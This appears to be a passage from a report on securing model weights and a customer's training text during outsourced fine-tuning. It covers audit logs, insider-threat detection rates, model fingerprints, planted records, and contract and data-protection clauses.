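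The customer can reduce this problem by planning for deletion before it sends the data. If it releases its key only to an approved program in a TEE, it can destroy the key after the job and leave the host with unreadable files. Copies that expire at the end of a project, which RAND recommends, can work the same way. Neither method helps if somebody, such as one of the four data engineers, copied the text while it was readable.

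## Logging access and judging whether the logs catch an insider

If one of the four data engineers copies the customer's text, the only trace may be a few lines in a log. The owner may be able to use logs to notice a theft before it is complete, or to work out afterwards what the thief took, but logs don't prevent theft.

### What to record

A log entry gives at least a time, an account and an action. A tuning job should produce entries for these events:

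| Event | What to record | What would stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Account, device, location | A device that nobody approved |
| Read of a weight file | Account, program, amount read | Any program except the signed training program |
| Read of the training text | Account, record numbers | Many more records than that person usually opens |
| Checkpoint write | Hash, location, job | A checkpoint that no job should have produced |
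| Job submission | Program hash, settings, approver | A program missing from the approved list |
| Outbound transfer | Connection, destination, size | More data than the day's results explain |
| Use of a drive or disc | Serial number, machine | Any drive that can be written to |
| Physical entry | Person, escort, times in and out | Someone typing in a room that nobody has entered |

When someone reads a record, the log entry should give the record's number but not its text, because otherwise the log becomes another copy of the customer's data.

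Some thefts show up only when someone compares several logs. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 200 staff, 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack. In one attack, an employee's personal job loads the main model checkpoint, leaving traces in both the AI chip and storage logs. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, the detection software caught 62% of the attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems. It caught 81% when it also passed suspicion along the links between people, machines and jobs. Those links depend on each person having their own account.

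The simulated company produced about 2,000 log entries per person per day. At that rate, the 12 engineers would generate 24,000 entries a day and about 2 million over the 84-day job. If each entry takes up 1 KB, the whole log would be only 2 GB, but nobody could read it all, so software has to filter the entries for human review.

### Making the log hard to alter

An administrator who copies the weights has a reason to delete the log entries that show it. Append-only storage makes this harder because it allows new entries but blocks changes to old ones, including deletion, until a set date. This protection depends on who can change that setting, so the people who run the machines that hold the weights should not also control the log storage.

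A hash chain makes tampering visible. Each entry is stored with a hash calculated from the entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = Hash(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone deletes entry 500, the hashes from that point on no longer match. A thief who controls the whole log could recalculate them, so the owner also has to send the latest hash to someone whose copy the thief can't change, such as the customer. At one 32-byte hash an hour, the customer would receive about 65 KB during the job and learn nothing about the log's contents. The thief could then rewrite only the entries made since the last hash was sent without detection.

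The chain shows that somebody has removed an entry but can't restore it. So that a copy survives, the machines should send every entry straight to a separate log server on which neither the outside staff nor the machines' administrators have accounts. In the enclave plan, the server for the weight machines has to be inside the enclave, because the 1 kbit/s connection can carry only 10.8 MB a day, or about 11,000 entries, and the engineers' results need some of that capacity. The connection can easily carry the hourly hash and any urgent alerts.

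These measures protect an entry only after a machine has written it. An intruder who controls the machine can write false entries or stop writing them, so the log server should raise an alarm when a machine stops sending entries. Records from equipment the intruder doesn't control, such as the door and the outbound connection, provide a further check.

### Who should read it

The reviewer should be someone who cannot perform the actions the log records, which rules out the engineers, their employer and the administrators of the machines that hold the weights. The customer has the strongest interest in who reads its text, and can review the log entries for that access itself if the contract gives it audit rights.

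Thiergart and colleagues call for a team that draws on information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security. This helps because a security analyst may see that an engineer logged in at 3 a.m., while human resources knows that she is travelling. Their draft standard also requires closer monitoring of people with more sensitive access, and lets the team suspend someone's access when signs of risk appear.

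### When theft looks like work

Flagging every access to confidential files won't reveal which insider is stealing them, because people on a tuning project read such files all day as part of their job. A data engineer who opens 400 customer records a day to correct them will see 24,000 in 60 working days, and the access log will look the same whether or not she photographs them.

Strict access limits make the logs much easier to review. Under the enclave plan, no outside engineer has any reason to read the weight file, so a single attempt justifies a phone call. On an ordinary cluster, tuning jobs read that file with the engineers' own permissions, so the same entry would appear every day and be almost useless to the reviewer. The outbound log is equally easy to review. The engineers' test results average about 0.24 MB a day, so a thief who used the rest of the 10.8 MB allowance would increase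 outbound traffic about 45-fold.

Access to the text is harder to judge because the data engineers need so much of it. The best available method is to compare each person's activity with their own habits. In Canale's simulation, 39 attacks involved unusually large reads or transfers that appeared in only one log, and every detector that kept false alarms to a manageable number missed them. Canale then compared each account's reading with the usual amount for that account, table and hour of the day, and did the same for large transfers between sites. This caught 29 of the 39 without adding false alarms. A version that ignored the time of day raised alarms about nightly backups. Canale designed the check after seeing which attacks had escaped, so it might do worse on new ones. It would also miss a data engineer who copied only the records she was supposed to read.

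### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when theft is rare. The 12 engineers work for 84 days, which gives 1,008 person-days. Suppose that an engineer steals something on one of those days, and that the detector flags 90% of bad days and 1% of innocent ones. It will raise about 10 false alerts, since 1% of 1,007 is 10.07, and on average 0.9 real ones. The chance that a given alert is right is

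0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 10.07) ≈ 8%

The result is much worse for a large supplier that monitors everyone. These are the figures for both cases:

| Monitored staff | Person-days | Bad days | Real alerts | False alerts | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 engineers | 1,008 | 1 | 0.9 | about 10 | 8% |
| 1,000 staff | 84,000 | 1 | 0.9 | about 840 | 0.1% |

For half the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 0.09% of innocent days in the small team and about 0.001% at the large supplier.

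The example also overstates how reliable alerts are by assuming that there is a thief. With the invented 1% risk per engineer from the threat model, about nine projects in ten would have no thief, and all their alerts would be false. Across many such projects, if each thief acted on only one day, about 1% of alerts would be correct.

The small team can still manage this. It would get ten false alerts in 84 days, about one every eight days, and if each takes two hours to check, that is 20 hours of work. The larger supplier would get ten a day and need 1,680 hours over the same 84 days, roughly a year's work for one person. After a few hundred false alerts, a reviewer is also likely to dismiss the real one. An owner with a few outside engineers should therefore monitor them separately instead of relying on alerts from a system that covers the supplier's whole workforce.

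False alerts also put honest engineers under suspicion. At a 1% daily rate, an honest engineer has a 57% chance of being flagged at least once in 84 days, so about six of the 11 would be. *HBEE* (2026), a simulation study of insider detection, warns that illness, family circumstances, a change of role or neurodivergence can look like signs of an insider threat. It recommends using flags to decide what a person should investigate, never to punish someone automatically. Suspending an engineer's access for an afternoon while someone checks is reasonable, provided she can explain and her employer doesn't treat the suspension as a finding of guilt.

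### How researchers test detectors

Companies rarely publish records of their employees' behaviour, so most research uses simulated logs. The standard set comes from CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University. It contains logins, emails, web visits, file use and device connections for invented employees, including scripted insider incidents.

Many studies report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are right) and recall (the share of bad cases caught):

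F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested four detectors on CERT, and they scored between 0.91 and 0.96. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which a language model fine-tuned on descriptions of users' behaviour scored 0.89 on the same version of CERT. The detector in the worked example catches 90% of bad days but would score only 0.15, because so few of its alerts are right.

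Studies that count false alarms per day are more useful. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) cut false alarms on CERT from about 80 a day to 6.3 by requiring corroborating evidence, with an F1 score of 0.675 for identifying insiders. Over 84 days, that rate would still produce more than 500 false alarms. On the same kind of data, Canale caught 89% of the insiders' activity at 291 false alarms a day, or 46 to 47% at 1.5 to 5.4 a day.

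Language models can also review alerts that other software raises. In Canale's simulation, two of Google's Gemini models dismissed about 90% of the false alarms, but they dismissed so many real alerts that 31 to 44% of the attacks already caught disappeared from the analysts' list. Canale then sent the most serious alerts straight to people and let the model dismiss others only when it was very confident. With the newer model, Gemini 4, the full system caught 61% of attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day. Of the attacks left to its judgement, the model missed none of 25 in the first three simulated runs and four of 23 in the next three. If there are only ten alerts in 84 days, a person can review them all.

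Flynt tested ten language models on 51 days of simulated logs containing three insiders. Models that were equally good at judging cases differed about a hundredfold in how many false alarms they raised on ordinary activity. In one scenario, an attacker used a phone call to take over an employee's account. The weaker models noticed the attack but blamed the employee. That mistake is serious for a project in which stolen credentials are one of the main threats.

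Flynt's test also shows that the time window matters. One insider copies files on the first day, compresses them on the second and moves them to a cloud folder or a removable drive on the third. Software that examines each day separately does not connect these steps. Requiring two warning signs before raising an alert reduces false alarms, but it misses a careless insider who leaves a trace in only one place, such as a password pasted into shared code.

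### Why high scores may not carry over

The share of bad cases in the test data strongly affects a detector's score. In Yu and colleagues' simulated logs, 5 billion of the 25 billion entries belong to attacks. If a fifth of all days were bad, the detector in the worked example would be right in 96% of its alerts instead of 8%. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used a lower share, 1% of log entries, but even that is ten times the rate of bad days among the 12 engineers. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is an even worse measure. Flynt cites a 2025 system with 96.6% accuracy on CERT, but software that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate on the 1,008 person-days.

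The simulated behaviour may also be too simple. Yu and colleagues asked five experts to rate the realism of sample log entries from 1 to 5. CERT averaged 1.78, largely because its text is close to meaningless, while logs from a competition between student teams averaged 4.25. Their own logs, in which language models play the employees of three organisations, averaged 4.20. The four detectors scored only 0.69 to 0.82 on these logs. Detectors trained on CERT and tested on the new logs typically flagged all normal activity as malicious. These results show that scores depend on the dataset, but because the new logs are also simulated, they do not show how well the detectors would perform in a real company.

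A detector's scores may also depend more on who someone is than on what they do. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) studied a language model trained on normal days from CERT. The model gives a day a high score if its text is hard to predict. The usual test compares an insider's bad days with normal days from the whole company, and 99.53% of those comparisons involve two different people. Angdembay instead compared each insider's bad days with the same person's normal days. The bad day scored higher 68% of the time when the score included profile details such as the person's place in the organisation, and 85% of the time when it covered only behaviour. An outside engineer differs from the owner's staff in many harmless ways, so a detector trained on those staff might flag her from her first day.

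Detection rates fall further for new kinds of theft. Canale's full system caught 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules but only 17% of other types. It did worst on real data, 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory that included testers posing as attackers. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, it detected the testers' activity only once. The test was hard because the data contained only one kind of log and nothing linking people to their machines, but it is still the strongest evidence here that simulated results may not carry over to a real network. Canale's simulated company also had about 35 attacks a day, far more than any real company of its size.

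A supplier that quotes a detection score should therefore say how many false alarms its system raises per day and whether the system was tested on real logs. For the 12 engineers, a few fixed rules, such as no reads of the weight file and no writable drives, are more trustworthy than a general score for suspicious behaviour.

### How long insider cases last

Organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident in 2025, down from 86 in 2023, according to DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026). DTEX sells products for managing insider risk and sponsored the underlying study, Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), which covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, including careless mistakes and outsiders using stolen credentials. At the 2025 average, a leak that began on day 30 of the tuning job would continue until day 97, almost two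 weeks after the engineers had left.

SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives separate averages for identifying a breach (183 days) and then containing it (another 64 days), but these cover breaches of every kind.

The best figures on how long insiders go unnoticed come from studies of fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third lasted less than six months and 5% more than five years, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. Theft of weights or text could take longer to discover, because fraud often involves repeated payments that give an employer many chances to notice, whereas somebody may need to copy a file only once. These figures also exclude cases that nobody discovered.

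The owner should keep the logs well beyond day 84. Half of the frauds lasted more than a year, so two years is a reasonable minimum, and storing 2 GB for that long costs very little. The logs also contain personal information about the engineers, so the owner should set a date for deleting them.

People notice things that software misses. About 43% of the frauds came to light through a tip, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Professional Security's *fraud red flags and losses*. The engineers therefore need a way to report concerns to the weight owner without going through their own manager. Physical searches matter too. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Man Accused of Bugging OpenAI Said Elon Musk Was His Role Model* that OpenAI's security team found a hidden recording device in its offices in September 2026. No file log would have revealed that device.

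### Marking each copy of the weights

A fingerprint is a hidden feature that identifies a model. If a model resembling the owner's appears on a public website, a fingerprint can help the owner determine whether it is the same model and, if so, whose copy leaked. One common kind of fingerprint is a secret question that the owner has trained the model to answer in an unlikely way. The owner can ask a suspect model this question over the internet without seeing its weights.

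Giving each recipient's copy a different question and answer would also show which copy leaked. This could have helped in 2024, when an anonymous user published miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be a private model that its developer had shared with early users (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, 2025). *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) generates fingerprints from a written description, which might make it easier to produce one for each copy.

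Other methods identify a model by its fingerprint, a set of patterns already in its weights. The owner doesn't have to change the model, but every exact copy has the same fingerprint, so these methods can't show which recipient leaked a copy. *SELF* (2025) calculates the fingerprint directly from the weights, so it also needs access to the suspect file.

A fingerprint is of little use if further tuning erases it, and tests have given mixed results:

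| Fingerprint | Further tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chain&Hash, planted question and answer | LoRA on 6,000 to 52,000 examples | Erased |
| IF-SFT, planted question and answer | The same | Unreliable |
| KinGuard, planted as knowledge | The same | Survived better than the other methods tested |
| EverTracer, planted as memorised text | LoRA on the same three datasets | Remained strong |
| Prompt2Fingerprint | Two datasets, one of them medical | Survived in most models |
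| SELF, patterns in the weights | Tuning heavy enough to damage the model | Still matched |

The first three results come from *KinGuard* (2026) and the fourth from *EverTracer* (2025), each of which tested its own method against competing ones. The pattern is plausible, since a single odd answer is easier to overwrite than knowledge spread through the model. The adapter job has about 250,000 examples, nearly five times as many as the largest LoRA test. But adapter training leaves the original weights unchanged, so the job itself can't erase a fingerprint in them, though later tuning by a thief could.

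All of these tests concern ordinary tuning. Nasery and colleagues examined ten fingerprinting methods that work by querying the model, and found that someone who held the weights and wanted to hide their origin could defeat nine of them almost completely, with little loss of quality. A fingerprint is therefore most likely to catch a thief who is careless or doesn't know about it, and failing to find one in a suspect model doesn't clear the person who published it.

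A fingerprint also identifies the leaked copy but not the person who leaked it. Under the enclave plan, none of the 12 engineers receives the weights, so a match would show only that the leaked file came from the weight machines. The owner would need the logs to find out who had access to those machines.

### Planting records in the training text

The data owner can mark its text by adding invented customers whose email addresses and phone numbers it controls. If a message arrives at one of those addresses, somebody outside the project has probably obtained the record. The owner can also tell which data engineer's share the record came from if it plants different customers in each share. The invented details must not belong to a real person, and only the people who planted them should have the list.

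Planted records work best against large thefts. Each of the four data engineers has a share of about 250,000 records. If the owner plants 100 false records in each share, a thief who copies 5,000 records at random has an 86% chance of taking at least one of them, but a thief who copies 50 has only a 2% chance. Even after a large theft, the owner can detect it this way only once somebody uses or publishes a planted record.

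The same planted records can show whether someone has trained another model on the text. The data owner prompts the suspect model with the start of a planted record and checks whether it completes the invented phone number. If the suspect model memorised text at the same rate as the small models tuned on Enron's emails, 20 planted numbers that each appeared once would produce about seven to nine matches, far more than guessing would. EverTracer's results suggest that memorised text can survive further tuning, but its planted text was meant to identify a model, not to trace a client's dataset.

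Planted records can conflict with other safeguards. Removing duplicates deletes the extra copies that make a planted number easier to recover, and pseudonymising the text replaces the number unless the data owner adds the planted records afterwards. Differentially private training makes the model unlikely to memorise the planted records as well as the real ones. The data owner can still trace stolen text, but will have trouble proving that the model was trained on it.

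## What a contract can and cannot isolate

A data owner may learn from a planted record that somebody has leaked its text, but it needs legal rights to inspect the supplier's laptops, claim damages or stop a competitor from using the copy. Most of those rights come from contracts. Sometimes a contract is also the only protection a file has against an outsider. If an engineer can open the weight file and has merely promised not to copy it, the owner has contractual isolation, which lasts only as long as the engineer keeps that promise.

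The weight owner needs at least two contracts for the job with the 12 engineers, one with the engineers' employer and one with the customer that supplies the text. Each engineer should also sign a confidentiality agreement with the owner, since the contract with her employer may not give the owner a claim against her personally.

Negotiated fine-tuning contracts are rarely public, but tuning services publish their standard terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) cover Tinker, the company's training interface, and contain versions of most clauses a tuning client needs. Large customers can sign a separate agreement that overrides these terms.

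### Secrecy, use and ownership

A confidentiality clause defines what is secret, who may see it and how long it must stay secret. Under Thinking Machines Lab's terms, each side must protect the other's secrets as carefully as its own, and with at least reasonable care. It may share them only with staff and contractors who need them and have accepted similar duties. The duty lasts for five years after the agreement ends, or indefinitely for trade secrets. It doesn't cover information that has become public through no fault of the recipient. If a stranger posted the owner's model online, a supplier that still had a copy would no longer have to keep it secret under this clause.

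A permitted-use clause limits what people may do with material they are allowed to see. Thinking Machines Lab may use a customer's data only to provide the service and comply with the law, and it promises not to train its own models on that data. But other terms allow the company to anonymise personal data and use the result for its own purposes. It may also use any know-how in customers' suggestions, so an engineer who explains a training technique in a feature request could be giving the company the right to use it.

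This clause should stop the 12 engineers' employer from reusing the text, the model's answers or the training methods for other clients. A ban on working for competitors would go further, but California courts won't enforce most such bans against individuals.

Ownership clauses usually separate the original model from what tuning adds to it, as the LoRA formula W′ = W + γBA does. Thinking Machines Lab retains ownership of its own models (W) and claims no ownership of the customer's changes (BA). Owning the changes doesn't guarantee the customer a copy. The company may let customers download listed open models and the changes they made to those models, but downloads of its own models require its written agreement. The contract for the running example should name the owner of the adapter, the checkpoints and any merged model. It should also limit what that owner may do with them, because an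 adapter that belongs to the weight owner can still contain the customer's phone numbers.

### Location and subcontractors

A location clause names the countries, or even the rooms, where people may work and machines may hold the data. It has to cover viewing as well as storage, since an engineer abroad can read the text on a remote screen. Storage and processing can also happen in different places. With a "Global" deployment of Microsoft's AI service, for example, Microsoft keeps stored data in the customer's chosen region but may process prompts wherever it runs the model.

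A flow-down clause requires the supplier to bind its subcontractors to the same duties it has accepted. Thinking Machines Lab gives 14 days' notice of a new subcontractor that will handle personal data, and the customer can object if it documents a reason based on security or privacy law. The company currently lists four such subcontractors, including Google Cloud for computing and OpenAI for checking content. A client that competes with OpenAI would want to check this list before uploading anything.

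### Inspection, breach notice and deletion

Audit rights let the client check whether the supplier is doing what it promised. Thinking Machines Lab allows one audit a year, with 30 days' notice and an agreed scope, and may offer an independent auditor's report instead. If a client requested an audit on the first day of an 84-day job, the audit could not start until more than a third of the job was over, and the company would have a month to prepare. For a short project, the client therefore needs the right to inspect within a day or two and continuous access to the logs.

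The company must report breaches of personal data "without undue delay" where privacy law requires it. The terms set no similar duty for the theft of a training recipe that contains no personal data, although customers must report a stolen password immediately. The weight owner should ask the engineers' employer to report any suspected loss of files or credentials within a fixed number of hours, because a stolen login does more damage the longer it remains active.

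On request, Thinking Machines Lab will return or destroy confidential material, except for ordinary network backups, and certify any destruction in writing. The certificate can't prove that no copy survives, but it gives the customer a named person's statement to rely on if one turns up later. Without a request, the company may delete leftover content 30 days after the agreement ends, but it doesn't have to.

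### Who pays for a loss

A liability cap limits how much one side can owe the other. Thinking Machines Lab's cap is $100 or the customer's fees over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability for trial services at $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less. Thinking Machines Lab also excludes indirect losses such as lost profits, which would probably make up most of a weight owner's loss if a competitor got its model.

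Suppose that the engineers' employer has a similar cap and charges $1,500 per engineer per day. For 60 working days, its fees are

12 × 60 × $1,500 = $1.08 million

That is 1.4% of the $78 million that RAND cites as the cost of training GPT-4. Thinking Machines Lab's cap doesn't apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or breaches of the law, and the owner of the weights should insist on the same exceptions. But if one engineer steals the model for her own gain, her employer will argue that the misconduct was hers alone. The owner can avoid that dispute by setting a separate, higher cap for any loss of weights or text, whoever causes it.

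An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that other people bring. In Thinking Machines Lab's standard terms, only the customer gives one. The customer covers claims that arise from its dataset, and the cap doesn't limit what it might owe. In the running example, people whose records leaked might sue the customer, which would want the weight owner to cover those claims. The weight owner would want an indemnity from the engineers' employer, and evidence of insurance, since a small firm can't pay a large claim from its own funds.

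### Who can see data and weights on three services

The published terms of three managed services differ less on training than on who can look at the content:

| | Thinking Machines Lab | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training other models on the data | No | No | Only with the customer's permission |
| Staff access to content | Manual or automated checks for misuse | Review of inputs and outputs in limited circumstances | Employees may read flagged prompts and answers |
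| Tuned weights | Download possible for listed open models | AWS stores and manages them | No download from the serverless service |
| Training data after the job | Deleted on request, except backups | Not kept | Customer can delete it at any time |

The providers keep some right to look at customer data to catch misuse. Microsoft's reviewers need a manager's approval, use special workstations and retrieve flagged items one request at a time. Approved customers can have this human review switched off and then check that the "ContentLogging" setting reads "false". That confirms how Microsoft has configured the service, but the customer still has to trust that the setting works as described.

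A provider can also keep customer data for security reasons when the customer would prefer quick deletion. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company required 30-day retention of customer data for that model to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards.

Amazon backs its promises with a stronger control. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, a customer can encrypt its tuned model with a key it manages, log the service's requests to use that key and withdraw permission at any time, after which Bedrock can't open the model. The customer still depends on AWS's software to enforce the withdrawal and record the requests, but it can withdraw access itself instead of waiting for AWS to honour a request.

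Anthropic treats tuning data as customer content, but a customer can turn on a "Development Partner Mode" that allows Anthropic to train on the data the customer submits. A company whose account has such a setting should let only one or two administrators change it, because one click could undo a protection its lawyers negotiated.

### Trade secrets and reasonable measures

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Trade-secret law can also apply to someone who acquires a secret knowing, or having reason to know, that another person stole it. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an owner sue in federal court for damages and for an order to stop using the secret. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can award an additional sum of up to twice those damages. A European Union directive from the same year requires member states to offer comparable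 protection.

Both laws protect information only if it has value because it is secret and its holder took reasonable measures to keep it so. An owner with weak technical controls can therefore lose the lawsuit as well as the file. For example, in *Yellowfin Yachts v. Barker Boatworks*, decided by a US appeals court in 2018 under Florida's similar law, a boat builder accused a former employee of taking customer information. The company had restricted access to the information and kept it on a password-protected system. But it had also encouraged him to keep the information on his own phone and laptop, and he had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement. The court ruled that the company had not made reasonable efforts to protect the information, and the claim failed.

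A weight owner that let outside engineers copy its model to their employer's laptops would invite the argument that it hadn't taken reasonable measures to keep the model secret. If the engineers worked inside an enclave instead, the owner could show a judge signed agreements, a list of the few people with access and a log of every read. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, so a small company doesn't need to build an SL5 facility to have a claim. It does have to show which secret it lost, and recording the hash of each weight file at the start of the job gives it dated evidence.

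A contract can fill gaps in trade-secret law. Reverse engineering is generally lawful, so someone who imitates a model by studying its answers (distillation) may not have stolen a trade secret. A clause that forbids distillation gives the owner a claim against anyone who agreed to the clause.

Under US law, an agreement with an individual worker has to mention the legal protection for whistleblowers, or the owner can't recover the extra damages or its legal fees from that person. The owner has three years to sue after it discovers the theft, or should have discovered it, so it may need to keep its access logs for longer than the two-year minimum.

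### Duties under data-protection law

Under the GDPR, the customer that supplies the text is the controller, which decides why and how to use the personal data in it. The weight owner is a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf, and the engineers' employer is a sub-processor. Article 28 requires a contract between the customer and the weight owner, and another between the weight owner and the engineers' employer. A processor may act only on documented instructions and has to secure the data, delete or return it when the work ends, and allow audits. It also needs the controller's permission to bring in a sub-processor, and remains liable to the controller for the sub-processor's failures. A processor that starts using the text for its own purposes takes on the legal responsibilities of a controller.

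These duties explain why Thinking Machines Lab's terms put all their clauses on audits, subcontractors and breach notice in the annex on personal data. Only the general confidentiality clause covers secret weights and training methods, so a weight owner has to negotiate equivalent rights for them.

The controller normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the regulator, which is another reason to set a deadline for the supplier to notify the controller. The law firm MoFo also cites the EU's AI Act and its cybersecurity directive, NIS 2, as sources of security duties for organisations that tune models.

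The duty to delete may extend to the adapter. European regulators concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. AWS warns customers that a tuned model can repeat its training data and advises them to filter out confidential data before tuning. A customer that forgets to do so should delete the tuned model and train another.

Standard terms may exclude the data a client wants to use. Thinking Machines Lab forbids customers to upload health information, financial information and other sensitive categories. A bank that accepted these terms would breach them by uploading its customers' records, and might have to cover Thinking Machines Lab's costs if those customers sued. To use the records, the bank would need a negotiated agreement.

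### An export order that shut out everyone

US export rules can restrict what an engineer may see even when she works inside the United States. They treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

On 12 June 2026, the government went further. According to Anthropic, it ordered the company to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately and included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

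The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) reported the decision on Fable 5. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig responded that AI developers and their customers need to consider internal controls on users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Thinking Machines Lab's trade clause wouldn't be enough, because it has customers confirm that they are not under sanctions or based in an embargoed country, but not the citizenship of each person who logs in.

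A 19-day stoppage would use more than a fifth of the 84-day job. If the supplier keeps a verified record of each engineer's citizenship and residence status, the weight owner can close the affected accounts within hours and let the other engineers keep working. The supplier should keep this record separate from hiring decisions, because US law restricts discrimination by citizenship. The weight owner needs to know only whether each person may have access. The contract should also state who pays for days lost to a stoppage.

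### After the loss

A contract does nothing to stop a copy while somebody is making it. Afterwards, the owner has to notice the loss, prove who was responsible and collect the money. A rough estimate of what it can expect to recover is

R = d × p × min(L, C, A)

where d is the chance of detecting the theft, p the chance of then proving the case, L the loss, C the liability cap and A what the other side can pay. Suppose that a stolen model costs its owner $50 million, that d and p are both 50%, and that the supplier has $10 million in assets and insurance. With the $1.08 million cap, the expected recovery is $270,000, or about 0.5% of the loss. Removing the cap raises it to $2.5 million, which is still only 5%. The probabilities are invented, but a higher cap clearly stops helping once it exceeds what the supplier can pay.

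An individual engineer would normally have far less money to pay damages than her employer. If a foreign intelligence agency had recruited her, the agency would not be a party to the contract, and a US or European court would have little power over the agency. Prosecutors can sometimes charge the engineer, as they did Linwei Ding, but a conviction doesn't retrieve the information.

The plaintiffs in the public litigation over the Mercor breach tend to be people whose personal information the company held. Bindley (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that by late April 2026 Mercor faced at least seven class actions over the alleged exposure of workers' recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots. One suit covers more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web. The law firm Hausfeld filed another for such plaintiffs in federal court in California. SC Media's *Mercor subjected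 to several breach-related lawsuits* lists claims of negligence, invasion of privacy and breach of implied contract, which is an agreement that a court infers from how the parties behaved. Mercor denies the allegations and calls them speculative, according to the security news site teiss.

None of these accounts mentions a lawsuit by an AI developer, although the developers may have lost training secrets. Meta stopped giving Mercor work, and OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. A client has good reasons to avoid court, because it might have to describe the secret and prove how much the loss was worth. It may also have agreed to resolve disputes privately, as Thinking Machines Lab's customers do when they accept confidential arbitration. We therefore can't tell from the public record whether Mercor compensated its clients.

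Other recent cases show how hard it is to recover damages for a leak. In a suit over a breach at the software supplier Accellion, a federal judge refused to widen a class that could recover only nominal damages, a token sum awarded for a wrong and not based on any measured loss (Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit*). Another judge permanently dismissed a suit against the healthcare analytics company Arbor Associates, ruling that an increase in spam calls was not enough (Law360's *Healthcare Analytics Co. Beats Data Breach Suit, For Good*). A weight owner is somewhat better placed than these plaintiffs because it can point to its development costs and to what the thief saved by not training a model. The owner of the text may face much the same difficulty as the plaintiffs.

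A clause can also fail because a party never properly agreed to it. An appeals court refused to let the lending site LendingTree enforce its arbitration terms in litigation over data held by its supplier Snowflake, because the design of LendingTree's websites had prevented "mutual assent" (Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL*). The 12 engineers should each sign a confidentiality agreement, which is stronger evidence of consent than a notice on a login page.

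Even a complete victory in court can't make a published model secret again. People who have already downloaded it may be anonymous or abroad. Trade-secret protection also generally ends once the information is public, so the owner may have no claim against people who download it later.

### What contracts still do well

Contracts are better at deterring a supplier from reusing a client's work than at deterring an engineer who has a buyer for the model. The supplier has more to lose, since it has assets, insurance and other clients, and expects to be in business next year. The threat of losing clients has limits, as Mercor kept most of its largest ones, but it still lost Meta, an important customer.

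Contracts also settle in advance who pays for an investigation, who informs the people affected and who bears the cost of a stoppage. Without those terms, the two owners and the supplier would argue about money when they most need to share information.

The most valuable confidentiality protection in a contract is the right to impose technical controls. The weight owner can't install monitoring software on a supplier's laptops, demand a list of its staff or search its storage unless the supplier has agreed. The owner should obtain those rights before granting any access, while it can still choose another supplier.

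In their framework for outside evaluators, Hurel and colleagues make both sides responsible for contractual controls but only the developer responsible for technical ones. They also recommend assessing an evaluator's security before granting access. This division of responsibility also suits outsourced fine-tuning. The weight owner can ask the supplier for many contractual promises, but the owner has to build the technical barriers around its model.

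An auditor's certificate is a poor substitute for those barriers. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes a class action that links Mercor and LiteLLM with Delve, a company at the centre of what the site calls a fake compliance scandal. The site is a weak source and a lawsuit is only an allegation, but a client should ask what an auditor tested.

Most clauses become more useful when a technical control produces evidence of whether people are keeping to them:

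| Clause | Control that makes it checkable | What remains hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Named accounts and a log of every read | What a person remembers or photographs |
| Permitted use | Approved programs only, and planted records in the text | Reuse of know-how for another client |
| Ownership of adapters and checkpoints | A register of every file's hash and location, with downloads switched off | Copies made outside the register |
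| Location of work | Registered devices that connect only from approved sites | Who else can see the screen |
| Subcontractor flow-down | One account and hardware key for each approved person | A key that its owner has lent out |
| Limits on foreign nationals' access | A verified status linked to each account | Changes that the supplier hasn't reported |
| Audit rights | Append-only logs, with hashes sent to the customer, and attestation of the running program | Events that no machine recorded |
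| Breach notice | Alerts that reach both owners and the supplier at the same time | A theft that triggered no alert |
| Deletion certificate | Encrypted copies whose only key the data owner can destroy | Copies made while the file was readable |
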